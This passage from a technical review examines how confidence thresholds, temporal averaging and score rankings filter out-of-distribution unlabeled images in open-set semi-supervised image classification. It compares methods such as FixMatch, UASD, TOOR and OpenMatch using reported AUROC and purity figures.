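| 0.95 | 98.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.99 | 92.1 | 2.1 | 5.1 |

(The original calls the second column the "mask rate" and describes it as the share left out, but the formula given for it counts the images that pass.)

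Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of the pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. Their evidence is limited, because even a threshold of 0.99 kept 92% of the images at the end of training. The unlabeled images also all belonged to known classes, so the experiment shows how thresholds affect wrong pseudo-labels but doesn't test whether they filter out OOD images.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with OOD images making up half of the unlabeled set. On all three datasets, accuracy rose as the threshold went from 0.8 to 0.9, which they attribute to removing harmful OOD images. Accuracy was lower at 0.99 than at 0.9 because the filter then discarded most of the ID images too. The best threshold for SVHN must be somewhat higher than 0.9, since they settled on 0.95. A strict threshold reduced accuracy more here than in FixMatch, probably because more of the ID images scored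 below it.

The best threshold also depends on the dataset. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Sohn and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.7 when they had labels for 10% of the images. They used 0.9 in a variant with labels for 1%. Tuning the threshold requires labeled validation images, which are scarce in SSL.

### Thresholds that move with the network

A more basic problem with a fixed threshold is that most unlabeled images can end up above it. Nair and colleagues found that sharpening the targets tended to cause this for any static threshold, making it useless. FixMatch shows the same drift without sharpened targets, with 98% of its unlabeled images scoring at least 0.95 at the end of training. This was harmless because the set had no unknown classes, but if it had included thousands of trucks as an unknown class, a threshold that nearly every image passed could not have excluded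 many of them.

RealMix avoids this by fixing the share of images it rejects. For a batch $B$ of unlabeled images, it sets

$$\tau_B = \text{the } \gamma\text{-quantile of } \{s(x) : x \in B\}$$

and accepts only the images above $\tau_B$. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the 40% of the batch with the lowest scores contribute nothing to the unlabeled loss, however high those scores are.

The difficulty is choosing $\gamma$, which should match the share of OOD images. In the six-animal test, Nair and colleagues set it to 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.85 for mismatch proportions of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They did not tune these values, but they did rely on knowing the mismatch, which someone with unsorted images would have to estimate.

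Most of these settings are too low to remove every vehicle. At 75% mismatch, 100 unlabeled images contain about 25 animals and 75 vehicles. Rejecting 60 images leaves at least 15 vehicles among the 40 accepted, so three in eight accepted images would be OOD even with a perfect ranking. RealMix also rejects the same number of images from every batch, although the number of OOD images varies by chance. If half of the unlabeled images are OOD, a random batch of 64 will often contain as few as 28 or as many as 36 OOD images.

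RealMix's filter is also incomplete. The method blends each image with another before computing the loss. According to the pseudocode, it applies the mask only after blending, and only to the unlabeled loss. A rejected truck image can therefore still enter training as the fainter part of a blend with a labeled dog image.

UASD takes its threshold from images whose classes are known. At each epoch $t$, Chen and colleagues compute the mean score of a set $V$ of labeled images that they keep out of training:

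$$\tau_t = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} s_t(v)$$

The filter accepts the unlabeled images that score at least $\tau_t$. The images in $V$ must be separate from the training set because a network usually becomes very confident about images whose labels it has trained on. If the scores of all known-class images rise together, the threshold rises with them. Setting the threshold this way also doesn't require guessing the share of OOD images.

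The mean is a strict cutoff, however, because some images in $V$ score below it unless all of them score the same. The filter will therefore also reject similar ID images in the unlabeled set. When Yu and colleagues added UASD's filter to MixMatch, with 250 labeled CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 OOD images from other datasets, it accepted only 64% to 66% of the ID images. About 97% of the accepted images were ID, compared with 82% of the unlabeled set before filtering.

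The held-out set also requires data that is easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues describe it as 10% of the training data. For CIFAR-10, that would be 5,000 images. About 3,000 of them would be animals, more than the 2,400 labeled images used to train the network. But a mean can be estimated from far fewer images. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 images give a standard error of 0.02.

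Another way to choose a threshold is to look for a natural gap in the scores. Otsu published a method for this in 1979, to split the gray levels of a picture into two groups. It tries every possible cutoff $t$ and picks the one that maximizes

$$\sigma^2(t) = \omega_0(t)\,\omega_1(t)\,\big(\mu_1(t) - \mu_0(t)\big)^2$$

where $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ are the shares of images below and above $t$, and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the mean scores of the two groups. The squared difference favors groups that lie far apart, while the product of the shares, which is largest when the groups are equal in size, works against splitting off only a few extreme images.

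In their multi-task curriculum framework (MTCF), Yu and colleagues apply Otsu's rule to a separate OOD score rather than to softmax scores. They train the network to produce this score, which runs from 0 for ID to 1 for OOD, so images below the cutoff pass. For the first 100 epochs, they train the network on this task alone.

Otsu's rule needs no tuning, but it always splits the images in two, even if they form a single group. If the scores of 1,000 ID images were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the cutoff would be 0.75 and the rule would discard half of them. Yu and colleagues had a similar problem when there were few OOD images. With 2,000 OOD images among about 45,000 ID images, filtering lowered the classifier's accuracy from 88.2% to 84.8%, which they attribute to a wrong threshold caused by the imbalance between the two groups. Filtering helped when there were 5,000 or more OOD images.

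### One batch under every rule

Suppose eight unlabeled images in a batch score 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.91, 0.82, 0.74, 0.60 and 0.45. For RealMix's rule, let $\gamma$ be 0.5. For UASD's rule, suppose five held-out images score 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.72 and 0.45, with a mean of 0.80.

Otsu's rule takes the most arithmetic. A cutoff between 0.74 and 0.60 puts six images with a mean of 0.893 above it and two with a mean of 0.525 below it, so

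$$\sigma^2 = 0.75 \times 0.25 \times (0.893 - 0.525)^2 \approx 0.0254$$

This is the largest value, but a cutoff between 0.82 and 0.74 gives 0.0251. With so few images, a small change in one score could move the cutoff. That is a good reason to apply the rule to the whole unlabeled set, as Yu and colleagues do, rather than to single batches.

Later in training, the same images might score 0.999, 0.998, 0.995, 0.993, 0.985, 0.975, 0.965 and 0.955. Their order is unchanged, but every score is now above 0.95. Suppose the held-out mean has risen to 0.98.

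| Rule | Accepted early | Accepted later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.95 | 2 (0.97 and up) | 8 |
| Fixed, 0.9 | 4 (0.91 and up) | 8 |
| Lowest fraction removed, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 4 (0.91 and up) | 4 (0.993 and up) |
| Mean of held-out images | 5 (0.82 and up) | 5 (0.985 and up) |
| Otsu | 6 (0.74 and up) | 5 (0.985 and up) |

Both fixed rules have stopped filtering. RealMix's rule selects the same four images as before because it depends only on the order of the scores. Otsu's rule also depends on the spacing between scores, so it drops one image that it accepted earlier.

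UASD's rule still works in this example only because the held-out scores rose along with the unlabeled ones. That might not happen, since the network trains on the accepted unlabeled images but never on the held-out ones. If the held-out mean had risen only to 0.95, all eight images would have passed.

None of these rules can correct a bad ranking. If the image that scored 0.955 is a dog and the one that scored 0.999 is a truck, any cutoff that keeps the dog image also keeps the truck image.

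Some newer methods try to keep drifting scores from undermining the filter by making the decision before the main training. *LoFT* (2025) first filters with the confidence of a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, before that model has learned from the task's own labels. The threshold is fixed, but later training can't push these initial scores over it. *USE* derives its threshold from the distribution of entropy over the whole unlabeled set.

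*Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) adds a time cutoff for assigning pseudo-labels. Its classes form a tree, and a pseudo-label can refer to a whole branch. Once a branch reaches its cutoff, the method assigns no new pseudo-labels to it. In an experiment on species photographs with ten labels per class, most correct pseudo-labels appeared early in training, while wrong ones for OOD images appeared later.

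A filter can also reduce an image's influence instead of removing it. *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes UASD as an early threshold filter and lists later methods that use probabilistic outlier scores or give uncertain images a lower weight. Weighting avoids treating images completely differently when their scores fall just above and just below a cutoff.

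### Averaging predictions over time

Even with a good threshold, a single score is noisy because the network's output changes with random alterations of the image and with every update of the network. Huang and colleagues point out that as the accepted set grows, the scores of some OOD images may oscillate, so the filter accepts an image in one round and rejects it in the next. Both UASD and TOOR therefore average each image's predictions over time.

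UASD gives every past epoch the same weight. If $p^{(j)}(x)$ is the list of class probabilities at epoch $j$, then

$$q^{(t)}(x) = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} p^{(j)}(x), \qquad s_t(x) = \max_k q^{(t)}_k(x)$$

The order of averaging and taking the maximum matters, because taking the maximum first discards the information that the network changed its prediction. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives an image the probabilities (0.95, 0.05) in one epoch and (0.05, 0.95) in the next. Each prediction has a score of 0.95, so the average score is also 0.95, and the image looks safe to select. But the average of the predictions is (0.5, 0.5), which has a score of 0.5, the lowest possible with two classes.

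In general,

$$\max_k \frac{1}{t}\sum_j p^{(j)}_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{t}\sum_j \max_k p^{(j)}_k$$

with equality only if some class is at the top in every epoch. The score therefore measures both how confident the predictions are and how well they agree. Chen and colleagues argue that an image to which the successive networks don't consistently assign the same class probably lies out of distribution. Averaging does nothing, however, against an OOD image that gets the same wrong class every time.

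TOOR uses an exponential moving average, which gives recent predictions more weight. If $S^{(t)}$ is the list of probabilities in round $t$, then

$$\hat{S}^{(t)} = \eta\, \hat{S}^{(t-1)} + (1 - \eta)\, S^{(t)}, \qquad \hat{s}_t(x) = \max_k \hat{S}^{(t)}_k(x)$$

A prediction from $k$ rounds ago has weight $(1-\eta)\eta^k$. With $\eta = 0.6$, for example, the latest five predictions account for 92% of the total weight.

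The idea comes from Temporal Ensembling, where Laine and Aila use such averages as training targets. Their average starts at zero, so they divide it by $1 - \eta^t$ to correct for this. TOOR's formula doesn't include this correction. If its average also started at zero, then with $\eta = 0.6$ even an image with a constant probability of 1 for one class would score only 0.4 after the first round and would not exceed 0.9 until the fifth. An implementation needs either the correction or a different starting value.

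The moving average responds to change much faster than the equal average. Suppose a dog image gets a probability of 0.2 for "dog" in each of the first 100 rounds and 1 in every round after that. With $\eta = 0.6$, the moving average exceeds 0.9 by round 105, while the equal average doesn't reach 0.9 until round 800. This delay is less serious for UASD than the example suggests, because its threshold comes from held-out images whose averages rise just as slowly.

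Chen and colleagues want this inertia because, they argue, averaging over the whole history cancels out mistaken and overconfident predictions by individual networks. Huang and colleagues object that it also preserves noise from early training, and they report that the moving average works better. But their ablation compares the moving average only with no averaging, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

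Chen and colleagues tested how many predictions to average. In the six-animal test, they added a prediction to the average every epoch, every 10 epochs or every 100 epochs, so the final average covered more than 1,000, 100 or 10 predictions. Averaging fewer predictions led to higher error overall. Part of this effect may be unrelated to the filter, because UASD also uses the average as the training target.

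### How much do temperature and averaging help?

TOOR also divides the logits by a temperature of 0.8 before the softmax, which sharpens the probabilities. Huang and colleagues cite ODIN for this step, but ODIN uses a temperature of 1,000, which flattens them.

Their description of the formula contains a trap for anyone who wants to implement it. It refers to the numbers that go into the softmax as probabilities, but they have to be logits. If they were probabilities, the most confident prediction possible with six classes would be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and its score would be

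$$\frac{e^{1/0.8}}{e^{1/0.8} + 5} \approx \frac{3.49}{8.49} \approx 0.41$$

No image could ever pass a threshold of 0.9.

Sharpening the logits raises the scores, so more images pass a fixed threshold. For example, with six classes and five equal lower logits, an image that scores 0.90 at a temperature of 0.8 scores 0.81 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the threshold could therefore achieve some of the same effect as the temperature.

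Huang and colleagues measured how much each device contributes to the final classifier's accuracy. They tested the full method on three datasets, with half of the unlabeled images OOD. The known classes were the digits 0 to 5 in SVHN and the six animals in CIFAR-10. The third dataset combined labeled images of 60 CIFAR-100 classes with unlabeled ImageNet images of the same 60 classes and 40 others. The values are mean test accuracies over three runs, in percent.

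| Dataset | Neither | Temperature only | Averaging only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 88.97 | 89.15 | 91.10 | 91.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.49 | 76.63 | 77.97 | 78.25 |
| CIFAR-100 with ImageNet | 45.28 | 46.29 | 47.95 | 49.15 |

Averaging alone adds between 1.5 and 2.7 points. Temperature alone adds 0.1 to 0.2 points on the first two datasets and 1.0 on the third, where the standard deviation between runs was as high as 1.4. On CIFAR-10, the gain from temperature is too small to distinguish from chance, with or without averaging.

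The gains from averaging are clearer, but better filtering may not account for all of them. TOOR also uses the averaged predictions to decide which rejected images to recycle, based on the gap between the two largest averaged probabilities. A steadier average could therefore improve that choice even if the filter accepted the same images.

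## How well do the scores separate the two groups on different datasets?

A softmax filter can only be as good as its ranking of images by confidence. Wallin, Svensson and colleagues (2024) say in *ProSub* that softmax confidence can be a strong baseline for separating the two groups. This seems fair when labels are plentiful, since Hendrycks and Gimpel measured AUROCs of 95% and 97% for a fully labeled CIFAR-10. The measured values are much lower when labels are scarce, and several are below 50%, which means OOD images tend to score higher than ID images.

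Most studies report AUROC on separate test images, but a filter has to sort the unlabeled training images. AUROC can differ between the two sets because the network may have trained on each unlabeled image hundreds of times and never on the test images.

### Networks trained on labels alone

At the start of the training loop, the scores depend mostly on the labeled images. Yu and colleagues tested the softmax score using 250 labeled images from CIFAR-10 or SVHN, 25 per class. The OOD images were small ImageNet photographs (Tiny ImageNet), photographs of scenes (LSUN) and two kinds of random noise. Yu and colleagues don't say whether they scored unlabeled or test images. They describe existing detectors as unable to use unlabeled data, so they presumably trained the networks only on the labeled images. The table gives AUROC in percent.

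| Known dataset | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN scenes | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.9 | 54.3 | 32.4 | 45.4 |
| SVHN | 50.5 | 51.4 | 21.2 | 2.8 |

The ranking was hardly better than chance for photographs and worse than chance for noise. The 2.8% means that uniform noise scored higher than a real house number in about 97 of 100 pairs. Reversing the ranking would give an excellent detector, but only someone who already knew that the OOD images were noise would know to reverse it. Yu and colleagues note that such results conflict with the idea behind the softmax detector.

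These results cover only one label count. *OpenMatch* (Saito, Kim and Saenko, 2021) varied the number of labels, but its figures do not measure the softmax score. It added a one-vs-all detector, a separate small classifier for each known class. The "dog" classifier is trained to distinguish labeled dogs from all other labeled images. To score an image, the method takes the class that the main classifier predicts and uses the small classifier for that class to estimate how likely the image is to belong to it. These probabilities don't have to sum to 1, so a truck can get a low value for every animal, which softmax does not allow.

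Saito and colleagues measured these figures on test images, using networks trained only on the labeled images. The figures show how the number of labels affects separation, but not how well the softmax score separates the groups.

| Dataset | Known / unknown classes | Labels per class | Labels in total | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 50 | 300 | 63.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 100 | 600 | 64.7 |
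| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 400 | 2,400 | 76.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | All | – | 89.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55 / 45 | 50 | 2,750 | 76.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55 / 45 | 100 | 5,500 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 / 20 | 50 | 4,000 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 / 20 | 100 | 8,000 | 73.9 |
| ImageNet-30 | 20 / 10 | 130 (10%) | 2,600 | 80.3 |
| ImageNet-30 | 20 / 10 | All | – | 92.8 |

The CIFAR-10 rows use the same animal and vehicle classes as the six-animal test. ImageNet-30 is a set of 30 clearly distinct ImageNet classes. In the CIFAR-100 splits, no unknown class belongs to the same broad group as a known one, which should make these splits easier than the random split that Liang and colleagues used.

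On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 100 labels per class raised AUROC by less than one point, but going from 100 to 400 raised it by 12. AUROC was higher on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 at the same number of labels per class, although CIFAR-100 has many more classes. One possible reason is that all classes share the network's features, so the total number of labels also matters. The three settings with 2,400 to 2,750 total labels had similar AUROCs, between 76.6% and 80.3%. But the total number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because the 80/20 split had 4,000 and reached only 70.3%.

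Scarce labels also seem to affect some kinds of OOD images more than others. With 100 labels per class, the CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 64.7% for vehicles but an average of 80.8% for images from four other datasets. With all the labels, the difference almost disappeared (89.4% and 91.6%). Unfamiliar image quality is probably not the main reason the other datasets were easier, because one of them, CIFAR-100, has photographs that look much like those in CIFAR-10, and its AUROC was still 80.4%.

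The two studies report different results for images from other datasets. Saito and colleagues measured 78.9% with LSUN scenes and 80.5% with ImageNet photographs for a network whose known classes were the CIFAR-10 animals, while Yu and colleagues found values close to chance for similar images. The studies used different scores, label counts, known classes and training settings, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse softmax is than the one-vs-all detector.

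### The softmax score after semi-supervised training

The most direct measurements come from *SSB* (2023). Fan, Kukleva and colleagues trained networks with three existing SSL methods, none of which had a separate OOD detector, and computed the softmax score on test images. The methods were FixMatch; FlexMatch, which adjusts the confidence threshold for each class; and SimMatch, which also compares unlabeled images with labeled ones.

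The table's "present" columns give the AUROC for unknown classes that were in the unlabeled set, which are the classes a filter would have to remove. The last column gives FixMatch's AUROC for images from other datasets, which were absent from its training data. All values are percentages. Those marked ~ are calculated from the paper's averages over both kinds of OOD image.

| Dataset | Labels per class | FixMatch, present | FlexMatch, present | SimMatch, present | FixMatch, absent |
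|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 25 | 37.4 | 51.3 | 38.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 / 4 | 50 | 39.4 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 55 / 45 | 25 | 54.5 | 60.8 | 55.3 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 55 / 45 | 50 | 55.8 | 63.7 | 57.7 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 25 | 41.4 | 53.7 | 49.2 | 71.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 / 20 | 50 | ~44.3 | ~57.5 | ~49.5 | 71.8 |
| ImageNet-30, 20 / 10 | 5% of images | ~65.1 | ~61.7 | ~56.4 | 86.1 |

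On CIFAR-10, the FixMatch network gave a vehicle a higher score than an animal in more than 60% of pairs. Yet with 25 labels per class, the same network classified 91.9% of the animal test images correctly. The AUROC was higher on the 55/45 split of CIFAR-100 and highest on ImageNet-30, where the unknown-class image still scored higher in about a third of pairs.

Doubling the labels from 25 to 50 per class raised FixMatch's AUROC by only one to three points. FlexMatch's AUROC fell by ten points on CIFAR-10, but this drop may be chance because its results with 25 labels per class varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 8 points).

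In the last column, the same CIFAR-10 network that ranked vehicles above animals had an AUROC of 88% for images from other datasets, about 50 points higher than for vehicles. Part of this gap is probably because vehicles are harder to detect, since a network trained only on labeled images in OpenMatch already had a gap of 16 points. The rest is most likely because FixMatch had trained on vehicles with animal pseudo-labels.

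This problem isn't visible in the main graphs in *SSB* because they average the results for the two kinds of OOD image. For FixMatch with 25 labels per class, the average of 37.4% and 87.8% is 62.6%, which looks like weak but useful separation. Only the 37.4% matters for filtering, because a filter sorts the images that are in the unlabeled set.

Saito and colleagues also tested FixMatch, again with their one-vs-all detector. With 100 labels per class, adding FixMatch to training on labels alone lowered the AUROC from 64.7% to 60.4% on CIFAR-10, from 79.9% to 75.8% on the 55/45 split of CIFAR-100 and from 73.9% to 66.1% on the 80/20 split. On ImageNet-30, it raised the AUROC from 80.3% to 88.6%. Saito and colleagues suggest that the unknown classes in ImageNet-30 were easier to detect from the start, so FixMatch's confidence threshold kept many of them out. If so, training on unlabeled images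 can improve the ranking when it is already good but worsen it when it is poor.

*SSB* reports figures for networks at the end of training, but a filter has to work throughout training. A final AUROC of 37% doesn't rule out a better ranking earlier.

### Scores on the unlabeled images

A few studies measured the unlabeled images themselves. Fan and colleagues trained their own method on CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class and recorded which unlabeled images passed a softmax threshold of 0.95 during training. Their method includes an outlier detector but does not use it to select the classifier's training images. Of the unlabeled images, 94.2% passed, and 58.3% of those that passed were animals.

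This is slightly worse than no filter, because about 60% of the unlabeled images were animals to begin with. The threshold accepted 92.1% of the animals, so it must have accepted about 97% of the vehicles. This agrees with the AUROCs below 50% on the test images. Fan and colleagues wanted to keep the confident OOD images, many of which they consider useful for training, so they did not intend the threshold to remove OOD images.

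Yu and colleagues got a much better result on unlabeled images when they added UASD's filter to MixMatch. The filter accepted about two thirds of the ID images, and about 97% of the images it accepted were ID. The unlabeled set had 44,750 ID images and 10,000 OOD images from Tiny ImageNet, which implies that the filter accepted only about 10% of the OOD images.

Yu and colleagues don't report an AUROC for this filter, but its acceptance rates imply that it was at least about 60%. The filter accepted 66% of ID images and rejected 90% of OOD images. Every accepted image scored higher than every rejected one, so the ID image scored higher in at least $0.66 \times 0.90 \approx 60\%$ of ID-OOD pairs. In about 3% of pairs, the filter accepted the OOD image and rejected the ID image, so the order was wrong. In the remaining 37%, it accepted both images or rejected both. If half of those pairs were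 in the right order, the AUROC would be about 78%.

With the same number of labels per class, one softmax filter removed 90% of the OOD images and another removed almost none. The conditions differed in many ways. UASD averages predictions over time and uses a stricter cutoff. In the test by Yu and colleagues, the OOD images came from another dataset and made up 18% of the unlabeled set, compared with 40% in the test by Fan and colleagues. The two results are not enough to determine which of these differences mattered most.

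Huang and colleagues plotted TOOR's scores for all the unlabeled images, half of them OOD, in three settings. SVHN had 100 labels per class, CIFAR-10 had 400, and CIFAR-100 with unlabeled ImageNet images had 100. In the first two settings, most ID images scored close to 1, while the scores of OOD images were spread roughly evenly. In the third, the ID scores were still mostly higher, but the separation was less clear.

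Huang and colleagues give no AUROC, but if OOD scores were spread evenly between 1/6, the minimum for six classes, and 1, a threshold of 0.9 would accept 12% of the OOD images and a threshold of 0.95 would accept 6%. This is far better than FixMatch's ranking of vehicles and animals in *SSB*, but TOOR had at least eight times as many labels per class on CIFAR-10, used scores averaged over time and kept most OOD images out of the ordinary unlabeled loss. Huang and colleagues attribute the even spread to keeping those images out of the loss.

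They also report mean scores for the groups that TOOR formed. These are scores without averaging over time.

| Dataset | Accepted as ID | Rejected and not recycled |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-100 with ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.58 |

These means are weak evidence that the score separates images by their true class. TOOR used the score to form the groups, so the means would differ even if the score were unrelated to true class. For example, splitting uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 at 0.9 gives two groups with means of about 0.95 and 0.45. The means don't show how many OOD images TOOR accepted or how many ID images it rejected.

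Leaving out the recycled images also increases the contrast. TOOR recycles rejected images partly according to the gap between their two largest probabilities, so the recycled ones tend to have higher scores. In the third setting, the recycled images had a mean score of 0.72 and made up about 39% of the rejected images. Including them would raise the mean for rejected images from 0.58 to roughly 0.63.

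The mean of 0.78 for accepted images in that setting looks odd because the filter required an averaged score above 0.9. Huang and colleagues may have calculated the means without TOOR's temperature of 0.8, which could explain the difference. With 60 classes, if all logits except the highest are equal, a score of 0.90 at that temperature would be only 0.72 at a temperature of 1.

### Pretrained encoders

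An encoder is the part of the network that turns an image into features. Pretraining it on many images before using the task's labels should make up for some of the missing labels. Saito and colleagues note that networks pretrained on ImageNet can separate known and unknown classes well even before training on the new task. However, ImageNet's 1,000 labeled classes include trucks and ships, so a network pretrained on them has already learned to recognize the vehicles that the six-animal test treats as unknown.

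In *OpenCoS*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by pretraining without labels on the same images they later sorted. They used contrastive learning, which makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give them similar features, and to give copies of different images different features. They then averaged the features of the labeled images in each class and scored each unlabeled image by its highest cosine similarity to any of these averages.

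With only four labels per class, this score separated unlabeled CIFAR-10 animals from vehicles with an AUROC of 98.1% when 40% of the images were vehicles, 98.5% at 50% and 98.9% at 67%. So 24 labels can be enough to separate the two groups if the features are good.

Park and colleagues used a similarity score instead of softmax confidence because they considered it infeasible to train a good confidence-based detector with so few labels. Their encoder, a ResNet-50, was also much larger than the network that Fan and colleagues used for CIFAR. When Park and colleagues pretrained that smaller network in the same way, its classification accuracy did not improve much. The high AUROCs therefore don't show that softmax confidence would work well on a pretrained encoder, or that pretraining would help a small network as much.

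### From AUROC to purity

What matters for training is the purity of the accepted set, or the share of its images that are ID. If a fraction $\pi$ of the unlabeled images is ID, and the threshold accepts a fraction $a$ of the ID images and a fraction $b$ of the OOD images, then

$$\text{purity} = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1 - \pi)\, b}$$

Unlike AUROC, purity depends on $\pi$. For example, a threshold that accepts 80% of the ID images and 30% of the OOD images gives a purity of 73% if half of the unlabeled images are OOD, but only 47% if three quarters are.

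Much larger imbalances are realistic when someone collects unlabeled images without sorting them. In one test, Park and colleagues used 11 classes of scenery as the known classes and the rest of ImageNet as OOD images, so 98.9% of the unlabeled images were OOD. The threshold from the example would then give a purity of about 3%. To reach 90% purity while still accepting 80% of the ID images, the filter could accept only about one in a thousand OOD images.

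The threshold also affects how well the filter works, even when the ranking and the mismatch stay the same. Park and colleagues set theirs a number of standard deviations below the mean similarity score of the labeled images. The table shows how that number affected the filter in the test with 40% vehicles, where the AUROC was 98.1%. The last column is calculated with the purity formula.

| Standard deviations below the mean | ID accepted (%) | OOD accepted (%) | Purity (%) |
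|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.6 | 0.2 | 99.7 |
| 3 | 85.6 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 4 | 98.6 | 25.5 | 85.3 |

Two rankings with the same AUROC can also differ greatly in purity at the top, where a filter selects its images. Suppose there are equal numbers of ID and OOD images. If 80% of the ID images score higher than every OOD image and the other 20% score lower than all of them, the AUROC is 80%, and a threshold can accept 80% of the ID images and no OOD images. The AUROC is also 80% if 20% of the OOD images score higher than every ID image and the other 80% score lower than all of them. In that case, a strict threshold accepts only the overconfident OOD images, and the best possible purity is 83%, which requires accepting every ID image.

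Purity describes the accepted set as a whole. For a single image with score $s$, Wallin and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that it is ID:

$$P(\text{ID} \mid s) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{ID}}(s)}{\pi\, p_{\text{ID}}(s) + (1 - \pi)\, p_{\text{OOD}}(s)}$$

Here $p_{\text{ID}}(s)$ and $p_{\text{OOD}}(s)$ describe how common the score $s$ is in each group. Suppose a score of 0.95 is eight times as common among ID images as among OOD images. An image with that score has an 89% chance of being ID if half of the unlabeled images are OOD, 73% if three quarters are, and only 8% if 98.9% are. Whether a score is high enough to accept an image can therefore depend on the share of unlabeled images that are OOD.

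This formula requires the distribution of scores in each group, which is difficult to find when nobody has sorted the images. Wallin and colleagues estimate the two distributions during training by fitting a pair of curves to the scores in each batch. Their score is based on angles between features rather than softmax confidence, and their algorithm still takes the share of ID images, $\pi$, as an input.

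## Why do networks become confident about unknown classes as training proceeds?

Even a network trained only on labeled images can assign high confidence to an image from an unknown class. Ordinary training doesn't limit confidence on images outside the labeled classes, and such images may share features with labeled ones. Semi-supervised training can then raise a fairly high confidence to near certainty.

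### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network becomes almost certain of some class if the input moves far enough from the training data. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. As long as the same units stay at zero, the network is a linear function plus constants, so the space of possible inputs splits into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear function.

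Suppose one multiplies every pixel value of an image $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the scaled image eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The gap between the largest logit and each of the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the softmax score approaches 1. The theorem requires only that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in a region, and it holds for almost every starting image.

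For example, let $v_k \cdot x$ be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes, with all $a_k$ equal to zero. The score is 0.41 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.94 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.997 at $\alpha = 20$. With a temperature of 1,000, the score still reaches 0.997, but at $\alpha = 20{,}000$.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, but Hein and colleagues also tested images within the allowed range. They multiplied random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network, and then reduced any pixel values above the maximum to the maximum. The network was still more than 95% confident on over 99% of the resulting images. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values in uniform noise exceed the maximum, so these images must be mostly white with colored specks. They are valid inputs, but a collection of photographs would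 contain few of them.

Hein and colleagues also tried to remove the problem by training the network to give every class equal probability on noise images, first altering each image to make the network as confident as possible. The table compares this with ordinary training on all the CIFAR-10 labels. The scores are averages, and all values are percentages.

| OOD images | Score, ordinary → noise-trained | AUROC, ordinary → noise-trained |
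|---|---|---|
| Smoothed noise | 82.5 → 10.0 | 82.7 → 100.0 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0 → 26.3 | 85.0 → 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4 → 76.4 | 85.6 → 85.2 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 73.8 → 74.5 | 87.2 → 85.8 |
| ImageNet photographs | 75.7 → 74.4 | 85.8 → 85.9 |

The extra training nearly solved the problem for noise and house numbers but did not help with ordinary photographs. The unknown classes in SSL are usually ordinary photographs, so their high confidence scores must have another cause.

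### Shared shapes and backgrounds

In the six-animal test, birds are a known class and airplanes an unknown one. Many photographs of both show a winged outline against the sky. Saito and colleagues say their detector has trouble with outliers that look like known classes, and they expect any other detector to have the same trouble.

Suppose the sky adds 2 to the bird logit, the winged outline adds 1.5, and feathers and a beak together add 2, while the other five logits are zero. An image of a bird with all these features has a bird logit of 5.5 and a score of 0.98. An image of an airplane has only the sky and the outline, so its bird logit is 3.5 and its score is 0.87. The bird correctly scores higher, and a threshold of 0.95 separates the two images.

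Further training on the labeled images can push the airplane past the threshold even if the network never sees an airplane. The loss on the bird is $-\ln 0.98 \approx 0.02$. Because this is not zero, training keeps widening the gaps between logits. If all the gaps grow by half, the bird scores 0.999 and the airplane 0.97. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, slows this growth. Hein and colleagues used it in all their networks, including the ordinary ones in the table.

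In this example, rising confidence makes a fixed threshold fail, but the two images keep the same confidence ranking. Pseudo-labels can do more harm because they train the network directly on the OOD images.

### How pseudo-labels reinforce themselves

For a pseudo-label $\hat{y}$, the loss is $-\ln p_{\hat{y}}$. Its gradient with respect to the logit of class $k$ is the predicted probability minus the target:

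$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k, \qquad y_k = 1 \text{ if } k = \hat{y}, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Training moves against the gradient. The logit of the pseudo-label class therefore rises, because $p_{\hat{y}} - 1$ is negative, and all the others fall. In FixMatch, an airplane goes through the following steps:

1. The network gives the weakly altered copy a probability of 0.96 for "bird". This exceeds the threshold of 0.95, so the filter accepts the airplane.
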